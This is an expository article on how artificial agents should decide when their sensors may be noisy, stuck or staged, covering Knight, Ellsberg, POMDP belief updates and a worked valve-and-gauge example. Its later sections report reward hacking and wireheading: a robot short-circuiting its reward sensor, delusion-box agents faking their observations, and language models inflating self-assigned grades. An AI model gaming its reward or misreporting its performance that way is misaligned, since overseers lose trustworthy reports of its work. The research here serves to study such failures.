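# Knightian and epistemic uncertainty about an artificial agent's own senses

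## What it means for an agent to doubt its senses

An artificial agent is a program, with or without a robot body, that chooses actions based on inputs from its surroundings. These inputs may be camera images, gauge readings, messages, the outputs of software tools or, if the agent learns by trial and error, reward signals. Any of them can be wrong. Decision theory, statistics and economics all address how an agent should choose when its inputs may be wrong. The question is older than artificial agents, and one of its central distinctions comes from an economist's 1921 book about business profit.

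The *state* is how the world is, whether or not the agent can see it. An *observation* is what reaches the agent through a sensor, a message, a tool output or a reward signal. The *observation channel* is the process that turns states into observations, and it may be accurate, noisy or false. Engineers often model these as a partially observable Markov decision process, which *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines as the possible states, the starting state, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the possible observations, and an observation function. The observation function represents the channel mathematically by giving the probability of each observation.

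An agent that cannot see the state can still assign probabilities to the states it might be in. Its *prior* is the probability it gives a state before an observation, and Bayes' rule updates that probability afterwards. Badings and colleagues give the example of a robot that detects obstacles through a noisy sensor. A naive robot treats every reading as correct and may at some point make a disastrous decision. A Bayesian robot uses the probability that a reading is correct to adjust its belief, and over time it grows more confident about where the obstacles are. But it needs that probability to do so, and much of the difficulty in this subject arises when nobody can supply it.

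*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(action, state)

An action that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 5. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

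### Noise, systematic error and global deception

Random noise is the mildest fault, because repeated readings expose it and averaging them removes most of it. If a thermometer errs by a degree or so, up or down, independently each time, its readings will disagree with one another, and the average of 100 readings will have a tenth of the spread of a single reading.

Averaging repeated readings does not remove systematic error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. The paper models this with a true reward, an observed reward, and a corruption function that takes the state and the true reward and returns the observed one. In the shower, the function returns the maximum, 1, whatever the true reward is. In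 other states, it may return the true reward unchanged. A thousand readings taken in the shower would average 1 and give no information about the true reward. Most methods of reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) allow for noise, but here the observed reward need not be an unbiased estimate of the true one. The paper also cites an actual case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game collected high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

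To catch a systematic error, the agent needs information from outside the faulty state. Everitt and colleagues consider "safe" states, such as the laboratory that built the robot, where the designers have made virtually certain that no corruption occurs. A safe state helps with the shower only if the robot can learn about the shower while it is there, for instance from a supervisor who knows the shower's true value. The robot also has to assume that the safe state is safe. If any corruption at all is possible, its observations fit the hypothesis that showers are good and cake-baking is bad just as well as they fit the reverse, and more data of the same sort can't rule out either one.

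In global deception someone or something stages every observation, including the checks. The laboratory, the supervisor and the spare sensor all belong to the stage. Simulation hypotheses, on which a computation in another world produces the agent's surroundings or, for an AI agent, those surroundings are a test, are of this kind. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows what observation can do here:

new odds of "staged" against "real" = old odds × P(observation if staged) / P(observation if real)

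On a perfect stage every observation is exactly as probable as it would be in the real world. The fraction equals 1 and the odds never move, after one observation or after a million. An imperfect stage is another matter. Suppose some glitch turns up in 1 in 100 staged episodes and in 1 in 10,000 real ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds of "staged" by 100. Not seeing it multiplies them by about 0.99, which is very little reassurance. So an agent may catch a careless deceiver, but no amount of looking will rule out a careful one. (The two glitch rates are also things the agent would have to know, and it is hard to see how it would have learned the rate for staged worlds.)

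### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

These faults leave the agent uncertain in different senses, two of which Badings and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car. If the same force is applied to the car several times, it reaches a slightly different speed each time because of small effects that no one can realistically measure. This is chance, or *aleatoric*, uncertainty, which a probability distribution describes well and further data will not remove. If the engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and weighing the car would reduce it. A single sensor can involve both kinds. The error in any one reading is aleatoric, while uncertainty about how noisy the sensor is in general is epistemic, and repeated measurement reduces it.

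The engineers know only the range of the car's possible masses. Badings and colleagues argue that without information about how likely the various masses are, there is no logical justification for reasoning about the probability that the car behaves in a certain way. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the agent has no grounds for a single probability.

Epistemic and Knightian uncertainty overlap but are not the same. If the factory published how often each mass occurs among its cars, the engineers would still not know their own car's mass, but they could assign well-founded probabilities to the possible values. Their uncertainty would still be epistemic but no longer Knightian. On a perfect stage, the agent cannot reach the evidence that would settle the matter, because that evidence lies outside the stage. If the agent also lacks grounds for a prior, its uncertainty is Knightian and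 will remain so.

Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why profit survives competition. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted probability judgements by where they come from. One can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die from general principles, but the chance that a building burns down has to be estimated by counting fires among similar buildings. In both cases the hazard becomes manageable. A champagne producer loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so he can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Fire insurance does the same for owners of buildings by pooling many of them. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can also estimate how the venture will turn out, and perhaps judge how good the estimate is, but his situation is so nearly unique that there is no class of similar cases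 in which to count successes. Knight used "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's.

Knight's distinction is less sharp than its later reputation suggests. He held that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only in degree, since nothing is absolutely unique and one can always group cases into a class by loosening the standard of similarity. He also conceded that people express their estimates as probabilities anyway, as so many successes in so many trials, and that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. A critic could fairly reply that an agent facing one decision may then as well pick a number and maximise expected utility.

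The distinction transfers easily to sensors. An operator with service records for ten thousand gauges of one model can count how often they stick. It is far from clear what an agent should count to estimate the chance that somebody is staging all of its current surroundings.

### Ellsberg's urn

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, complained in 1951 that Knight's uncertainties seemed to have surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities. A method proposed by Frank Ramsey, and later by the statistician Leonard Savage, makes the complaint precise by inferring a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine, they regard rain as more likely. Savage listed axioms for orderly preferences and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if they were assigning probabilities and maximizing expected utility, which reduces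 all their uncertainty to risk.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither obey the axioms nor wish to. The best known uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One ball comes out at random, and there are four bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
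|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People asked to choose between I and II, and then between III and IV, very frequently prefer I to II and IV to III. Each preference looks sensible, but no set of probabilities is consistent with both. Let the utility of $100 be 1 and that of $0 be 0, and write R, B and Y for the probabilities of the three colours. The expected utilities of the four bets are then R, B, R + Y and B + Y. Preferring I to II requires R > B. Preferring IV to III requires B + Y > R + Y, which simplifies to B > R, so black would have to be both less likely and more likely than red. Changing the prize doesn't remove the contradiction, because it rescales all four expected utilities equally.

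The pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay $0 on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

People usually choose the bets whose odds they know. Bet I wins with probability exactly 1/3 and bet IV with probability exactly 2/3, while bet II's probability of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and bet III's anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Ellsberg pointed out that caution about the payoffs alone would not produce this pattern, because all four bets have the same worst and best results. Caution about the probabilities would produce it. One rule with that effect is maximin expected utility, which finds each action's lowest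 expected utility over a set of admissible probabilities and chooses the action for which that value is highest.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to economists and statisticians, showed them the conflict with the axioms and let them reconsider, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms. Others violated them and, on reflection, stood by their choices, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Howard Raiffa concluded instead that people need more training in the axioms. The answers show that careful people can persist in choices that no single probability describes, but not that a well-designed agent should choose the same way. Anyone who thinks it should not can still accept Raiffa's conclusion.

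Knight considered a man who knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each. He concluded that if the man had to bet, he would have to act as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg tried nearly this case, with one urn of 50 red and 50 black balls and another of 100 balls in unknown proportion. Most people preferred to draw from the known urn whichever colour they were betting on. If they had acted as though the chances were equal, they would have been indifferent between the urns. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty can therefore affect people's choices even in a single bet, contrary to what he believed.

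Ellsberg called the underlying quality *ambiguity* and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of one's information. Reliability matters most for an agent's senses. On his account, ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if there are questions about whether to trust it. An agent with a million readings from a gauge of doubtful accuracy would be in this position. Ellsberg also noted that a subject faced with the unknown urn can wonder whether the experimenter has rigged it, and if so how. An agent has to ask the same question about a channel that someone else may control.

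### The robot, the gauge and the valve

In an example with stipulated numbers, a robot must either open a valve or call a person. The state is either *safe* or *dangerous*, and the robot cannot see which. Its only observation is a gauge reading of "safe". The reward for opening the valve is +10 if the state is safe and -100 if it is dangerous. The reward for calling a person is +2 in either state.

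The robot assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to the valve being safe and 0.1 to it being dangerous. The gauge is either working or stuck, and the prior probability that it is stuck is s whether the valve is safe or dangerous.

| | If safe | If dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Payoff for opening | +10 | -100 |
| Payoff for calling | +2 | +2 |
| Probability that a working gauge reads "safe" | 0.95 | 0.10 |
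| Probability that a stuck gauge reads "safe" | 1 | 1 |

A working gauge is noisy. It gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases and misses 10% of dangerous ones. A stuck gauge always reads "safe", so it is systematically wrong when the state is dangerous, and checking it again cannot reveal the error. A single "dangerous" reading would prove that the gauge is not stuck, but the robot has not seen one.

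Everything in the table is a definite number, but s may not be. If the operator has service records for many gauges of the same model, s is a frequency and the robot faces risk in Knight's sense. If the gauge is of an unfamiliar make, or if someone may have tampered with it, the robot might be able to justify only a range of values for s, or no value at all. If the whole scene might be a drill, in which both the gauge and the person who answers the call are scripted, a value for s would not be enough, because the real stakes might not be +10 and -100.

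## Expected utility with an unreliable sensor

Once the robot has a value for s, the standard approach treats the condition of the gauge the same way as the condition of the valve, as a hidden fact about the world, since the robot can observe neither directly. The robot updates its beliefs about both by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The state therefore has four possible values instead of two, because the valve may be safe or dangerous and the gauge may be working or stuck. Badings and colleagues describe the general version, in which an agent knows that it is in one of several environments but not which one. If the designer adds the environment to the state as a hidden variable, the separate decision problems become a single partially observable Markov decision process.

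### The belief update

The usual reference for that model in AI is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They write the model's probabilities and rewards as three functions:

- T(x, a, x′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state x to state x′.
- R(x, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state x.
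- O(x′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state x′.

The agent keeps a *belief* b, which gives a probability to every state. After each action and observation it replaces b with a new belief b′:

b′(x′) = O(x′, a, o) × Σₓ T(x, a, x′) b(x) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

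Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. From square 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so it probably did not start there, and its new belief is 0.10 for square 1, 0.45 for square 2 and 0.45 for square 4. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has worked out roughly where it is even though every square it has seen looked the same.

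A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so the agent can forget the history. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves the one-step version, that an agent maximising average utility in a known environment needs only one thing from its observation, the probabilities of the states given that observation. It needs all of those probabilities, though. If s were 0.8, the robot would think the valve safe with probability 0.92 after a "safe" reading, but calling would still be the better choice.

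The agent scores an action by averaging the reward R over its belief about the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent therefore seems to collect reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct model makes the belief match the true probabilities, so the average is the reward the agent should expect. If the model is wrong, the agent can expect reward that it will not get.

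The calculation becomes very hard over many steps. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on adding belief tracking to language models, notes that solving it exactly is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) and undecidable for an unlimited number, so no algorithm solves every case. The approximate solvers it reviews all need the model, or at least a simulator of it.

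### Solving the valve example

The valve problem takes a single step, so it needs only one update. With s = 0.05, the "safe" reading changes the robot's belief as follows:

| Valve and gauge | Prior | Probability of a "safe" reading | Product | Belief after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, working | 0.855 | 0.95 | 0.81225 | 0.9317 |
| Safe, stuck | 0.045 | 1 | 0.04500 | 0.0516 |
| Dangerous, working | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.00950 | 0.0109 |
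| Dangerous, stuck | 0.005 | 1 | 0.00500 | 0.0057 |

The products add up to 0.87175, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The valve is dangerous with probability 0.0166, so opening it is worth 10 × 0.9834 − 100 × 0.0166, or about 8.2. Calling is worth 2, so the robot opens the valve.

If d is the probability of danger, opening is worth 10 − 110d, which exceeds 2 as long as d is below about 0.073. For a general s, the odds of "dangerous" against "safe" after the reading are

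0.1 × (0.10 + 0.90s) / [0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05s)]

These odds reach the break-even point, 8 to 102, when s is about 0.66. The robot opens if s is lower and calls if it is higher. If an operator knows only that the gauge is probably not stuck, then s is below 0.5 and the robot opens.

The same arithmetic gives the value of the gauge. Without a reading, opening has an expected utility of −1 and calling has an expected utility of 2, so the robot calls. With the gauge (and s = 0.05), it opens after "safe" and calls after "dangerous", which gives an expected utility of 7.4 before it takes the reading. The gauge is therefore worth about 5.4. Once s passes 0.66, the gauge is worth nothing, because the robot calls whatever the reading.

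### What a second gauge is worth

Suppose the first gauge has read "safe" and the robot can consult a second of the same model, with s = 0.05 for each and independent faults and noise. In 94% of cases the second gauge also reads "safe", and the value of opening rises to 9.7. In the other 6% it reads "dangerous", the probability of danger rises to 0.23, opening is worth about −16, and the robot calls. The probability-weighted average of the two cases is 9.25, compared with 8.17 without the second reading, so the reading is worth about 1.08. The robot should skip it if the time or money it takes is worth more than that.

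Suppose that a single fault, such as a short circuit in shared wiring, holds both gauges at "safe". The second gauge is then worth only 0.63, all of which comes from catching errors caused by the first gauge's ordinary noise. When the fault is present, the two gauges always agree, so the second cannot expose it. A second "safe" reading raises the probability of the fault from 5.7% to 6.1%.

The table shows the effect of that small rise if the readings continue. It assumes that all the readings, whether from one gauge or many, share the same possible fault and otherwise have independent noise.

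| "Safe" readings in a row | Probability of the fault | Probability of danger | Value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.007 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.009 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.0 |

A working gauge on a safe valve gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so a hundred readings without a false alarm are suspicious. The robot should call from the 75th "safe" reading on. By then it has good evidence that something is wrong with the gauges, but it has learned almost nothing about the valve, and its probability of danger is returning to its initial 0.1.

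Bovens and Hartmann found similar effects in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002). In their model an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If r is the probability that an instrument is reliable, a second positive report on the same point confirms the hypothesis more when it comes from an independent instrument than when it comes from the same one exactly if (1 − r)(1 − a) is below 1/2. The exception arises when instruments are probably unreliable and unreliable ones rarely give positive reports, because two positives from one instrument are then good evidence that it isn't a randomiser. A gauge stuck at "safe" corresponds to a = 1, so for the robot an independent gauge is always better.

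They also considered a single instrument that tests two different consequences of a hypothesis. Under some conditions, a second positive report lowers the probability of the hypothesis. This happens mostly when the instrument is unlikely to be reliable, a randomising instrument would usually report positives, and the tests are weak. Two positive reports are then mainly evidence that the instrument gives positive reports regardless of the truth.

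### Hypotheses that predict the same observations

A fault that also reproduced the false alarms would leave no such clue. Suppose an installer may have connected the gauge to a neighbouring valve that is known to be safe. The gauge then reads "safe" 95% of the time whatever the state of the robot's own valve. To keep the sums simple, let this be the only possible fault, with prior probability 0.05, and compare two hypotheses:

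- H₁: the valve is safe and the gauge is working.
- H₂: the valve is dangerous and the gauge is on the wrong valve.

Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis assigns to the observations. Readings can therefore change the odds between H₁ and H₂ only if their likelihoods differ. Here the likelihoods are equal for every possible sequence of readings, so the odds always stay at their prior value of 0.855 to 0.005, or 171 to 1.

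Readings can still rule out the combination of a dangerous valve and a working gauge. If about 95% of a very long series of readings are "safe", the probability of danger settles near 0.0055 and the robot opens. But if the prior probability of the wiring error were above about 0.71, the robot would call regardless of how many readings it took, so two robots with priors on either side of that figure could share all their data and still act differently.

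A different action might separate the hypotheses. If the robot could close the neighbouring valve and watch whether the gauge responds, H₁ and H₂ would predict different observations. The belief update allows for this, since O depends on the action, and Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world. So the result applies in full only when two hypotheses give the same probabilities to every observation under every course of action open to the agent. A perfect simulation of the agent's surroundings meets that condition by definition.

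### The case for maximising expected utility

Savage's theorem is one argument for the method, if one accepts his axioms. Another argument concerns bets that lose whatever happens. Suppose the robot will buy or sell, at its own probability, a ticket that pays 1 if an event occurs. It prices a ticket on "stuck" at 0.3 and one on "not stuck" at 0.6. Someone can buy both for 0.9 and collect 1 whichever is true, so the robot is certain to lose 0.1. This cannot happen if the robot's probabilities obey the ordinary rules.

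A similar argument supports Bayes' rule. The robot's prior probabilities imply that, if the gauge reads "safe", a ticket on "dangerous" is worth 0.017. Suppose the robot plans to ignore the reading and keep pricing that ticket at 0.10. A bettor can buy the ticket beforehand for 0.017, with the sale void if the gauge reads "dangerous", and sell it back for 0.10 if the gauge reads "safe". A small side bet on a "dangerous" reading makes the profit certain.

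Both betting arguments assume that the robot must buy and sell a bet at the same price. An agent that buys only below one price and sells only above a higher one can avoid the loss, so the arguments don't rule out using a set of probabilities. They also don't determine which probabilities the robot should hold. A robot with s = 0.05 opens the valve and a robot with s = 0.8 calls, but no bettor can guarantee a profit against either.

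The axioms are also open to dispute. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, discuss a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a single numerical reward can represent an agent's goals if and only if its preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, independence, is closely related to the sure-thing principle that Ellsberg's subjects violated. Hamidi and Deacon argue that it fails for goals with a limit on risk, such as gathering food while keeping danger within a survival budget. Suppose the robot's average chance of opening a dangerous valve after a "safe" reading must not exceed 1%. Opening every time carries a 1.66% risk, so the best it can do is open at random on about 60% of such occasions, whereas maximising an expected reward never requires randomising. A defender of expected utility can reply that the limit is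 a crude substitute for counting the harm of an accident in the payoffs. That seems right for a valve with known payoffs, but less obviously right for an animal that dies if it exceeds its budget.

### A probability for every fault

The method needs a probability for each fault, and how accurate it must be depends on the stakes. With a loss of 100, it was enough to know that s was below 0.66. If the loss from opening a dangerous valve is 400, the threshold falls to about 0.08. The robot then opens the valve if its estimate is 0.05 but calls if it is 0.10, and it takes a decent number of service records to tell these apart. Badings and colleagues make the related point that in long sequences of decisions, the best policy is often highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

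Simeone shows that an agent with only a fixed predictor can still rely on it if the predictor is *calibrated*, meaning that a fault is present in 5% of the cases where it gives a fault a probability of 5%. Checking these frequencies requires a class of similar cases, so calibration helps with common models of gauge but hardly at all with one-off sabotage. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is informative. A predictor that ignores the gauge and always reports the overall frequency of dangerous valves is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the robot no information about the particular valve in front of it.

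### Faults missing from the list

The list of possible faults must also contain the true one. Suppose the gauge is connected to the neighbouring valve and the robot's own valve is dangerous, but the designers listed only "working" and "stuck". In 20 readings the robot sees 19 "safe" and 1 "dangerous". The "dangerous" reading rules out "stuck", so the robot becomes certain that the gauge works. The 19 "safe" readings then lower its probability of danger to below one in a billion billion. The robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but more data has made it more confident in a false conclusion.

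Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, and argue that the formalisms of reinforcement learning rule out unlisted possibilities from the start. The standard model assumes that an agent will act in the environment in which it trained, and Bayesian methods need a defined space of hypotheses before they can measure uncertainty over it. Researchers have relaxed the standard model in many ways, including hidden states, noisy observations and ranges for unknown probabilities. But for each extension, they must still specify in advance, and in numbers, how the world might differ. Adding sensor noise to a driving model, for example, does not account for a new kind of actor on the road.

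Lehman and colleagues add that optimisation can make matters worse, because an agent trained hard against the anticipated risks may learn to exploit the assumption that there are no others. They also do not expect generalisation from past cases to protect against unanticipated risks. For example, it is wise not to eat an unfamiliar mushroom even if its features lie between those of mushrooms known to be edible. They concede that the failures of current systems keep changing, so their argument about the formalism is a better guide than their examples of brittle behaviour. Their preferred model is biological evolution, in which many different lineages arise and those that cannot survive new conditions die out. This process has produced very robust organisms, but countless lineages have gone extinct, and an operator with one robot and one valve cannot accept such losses.

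The economist Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as an opponent, rejected Knight's distinction and thought we may treat people as if they had a probability for every conceivable event. The difficulty is that some events can't be conceived of in advance. Lehman and colleagues borrow an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could give a probability for its invention, because identifying the event would have meant inventing the wheel.

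A Bayesian can answer that the robot can reserve probability for a possibility without describing it. Its list can end with a catch-all hypothesis, "some other fault", with prior probability c. This works well when c is small. Even if the catch-all meant that the gauge would certainly read "safe" and the valve would certainly be dangerous, with s = 0.05 for the rest of the list, opening would still be the better choice as long as c is below about 0.05. The robot can then ignore the unknown fault without knowing anything about it, provided that −100 really is the worst outcome and calling still pays 2, but an unlisted possibility may break those conditions too.

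If c is larger, the robot has to say how probable each observation would be under a fault that nobody has described. One option is to treat "safe" and "dangerous" readings as equally likely. The catch-all then fits strange readings well. If 10 of 20 readings are "dangerous", it fits the data about 27,000 times better than the best listed hypothesis, a working gauge on a dangerous valve, and the robot learns that its list is inadequate but not what to do about it. If the gauge is on the wrong valve, however, the readings look normal. The catch-all is true in this case, but normal readings are more probable under "safe and working", so 19 "safe" readings and 1 "dangerous" one reduce the catch-all's odds against that hypothesis by a factor of about 20,000.

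The designers could instead let the catch-all predict the data as well as the best listed hypothesis. Its odds against that hypothesis would then stay where the initial choice of c set them, whatever the data. So the catch-all keeps the mathematics intact, but the robot's choice may depend on numbers that nobody has evidence for.

Another reply is to let the list grow. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that, when it first meets a state outside its original model, assigns it an uninformative starting value. The method's bound on regret (how much less the agent obtains than one that knew the true environment) is competitive with those of methods that never face unknown states. This answers part of Lehman and colleagues' complaint, since nobody has to name the new states beforehand. The method suits an agent that acts over many episodes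 and can recover from early mistakes. It also depends on the agent noticing that it has met something new, which is hard when a gauge is on the wrong valve, because the readings still look familiar.

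## Learning from signals that may be systematically false

So far, the valve robot's payoffs have depended on whether the valve was safe, and the gauge has mattered only as evidence about the valve. Designers often have to tie the reward to something observable instead, because whatever computes the reward can't observe the state either. Suppose the robot earned +10 for opening the valve whenever the gauge read "safe", whether or not the valve was safe. A gauge stuck at "safe" would then earn the robot more reward than a working one, and the robot would have no reason to check it. One therefore has to ask whether an agent has a reason to learn the truth before asking how it can learn it from a channel that may be false.

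### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem using an imaginary device called a *delusion box*. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that is a program for the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. The agents in the paper are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every environment a computer program could generate. Nobody could build such an agent, but a lack of intelligence can't explain its choices.

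Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximise. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is part of its observation, so it programs the delusion box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't need to alter the rest of the observation, so it can still see the world.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for reaching a goal, halved for each step of delay, but it judges from its observations whether it has reached the goal. If the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success takes k steps, and reaching the goal in the world takes l steps, the agent will use the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 2^(k − l), if not sooner. With k = 3 and l = 10, that threshold is less than 1%.

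The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not to exist, it has the box produce a predictable sequence of observations. It then stops seeing the world, because doing so would only cause prediction errors.

A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it does not consistently use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that plans with full knowledge of the environment, and only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But most designers want an agent that does a particular job, and an agent that only wants to learn does not prefer a safe valve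 to a dangerous one.

The reinforcement-learning agent still has reason to watch the world for anything that could end its delusion, but not for anything its designers cared about. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible rewrite turns the agent into a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0. An optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code.

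### When a reward-seeking agent uses the box

The reward-seeker may be unsure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if not, so trying is worth at least P.
- If the agent does not try, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if not, so not trying is worth at most Pr + (1 − P).

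Trying is certainly better once P > Pr + 1 − P. Moving the terms in P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent uses the box once P exceeds 0.67 if r = 0.5, or 0.91 if r = 0.9. An agent that already does well by honest means therefore needs a higher P before it uses the box.

These figures are upper limits because the derivation assumes the worst case for the box, in which a world without one might give the full reward of 1 and a failed attempt leaves the agent with no reward from then on. Suppose instead that the agent has 100 steps left, that honest work gives 0.5 per step whether or not there is a box, and that the agent can give up after one failed attempt. The attempt then risks 0.5 and could gain about 50, so a probability of 1% is enough. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs.

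If the agent knows that it can always control its reward, the threshold disappears. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove this for a partially observable decision process in which the reward depends only on observations. ("Wireheading" means taking control of one's own reward signal, after experiments on rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.) Let γ < 1 be the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. Tampering earns 1 at every step, for a total value of 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). If honest actions earn at most r′ < 1, an honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r′ + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore worth more by at least 1 − r′, which is positive however much the agent values the future.

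*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if the reward from rewiring exceeds every genuine reward, rewiring is the best action under every belief, so better information about the state would not stop an agent from rewiring. A robot would rewire whether it was certain the valve was dangerous or had no idea.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which they trained by reinforcement learning on sentiment classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. In a second, it still graded itself but was rewarded by an external score. In a third, it had an external reward and did not grade itself. On summaries, Llama's self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared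 with about 0.20 in the third condition. The gap between grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and still about 0.55 when the reward was external, so much of the inflation was overconfidence that did not depend on rewarding the grade. On sentiment, where right and wrong answers are clear, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

Training produced this behaviour by reinforcing high grades. The experiment supports the claim about incentives more than any claim about deliberate choice because, unlike Ring and Orseau's agents, the models did not need to discover a channel and decide to seize it. Control of the reward did not always displace the task, since Mistral still reached 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models,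 which could inflate grades to influence whether people deploy them.

### Utility over the modelled world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that the fault lies in defining utility on observations. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states in that model, weighted by how probable the history makes them:

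u(history) = Σ P(modelled state | history) × U(modelled state, history)

Hibbard draws the idea from his own experience. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content about them. He would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they are. He can also watch a film without mistaking it for news of his dogs, because what he sees on the screen updates a different model from the one he has of them.

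One of his worked examples has a hidden switch that is either on or off. The environment sets it at random every fourth step, and it stays unchanged in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action correctly predicted the switch's state. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, which averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its own observation with any value. But it has learned a model in which overwriting the observation doesn't change the switch, so it predicts that it would have to guess and would average 0.5. It therefore doesn't overwrite its observation.

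The agent in this example avoids the box because information is useful to it, which is not always the case. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it no longer places a higher value on observing. His examples show that an agent can avoid self-delusion, but he does not prove this for a broad class of agents. He does prove that an agent will not rewrite its utility function to enjoy delusion later, because it judges the rewrite by its present utility function. This proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain.

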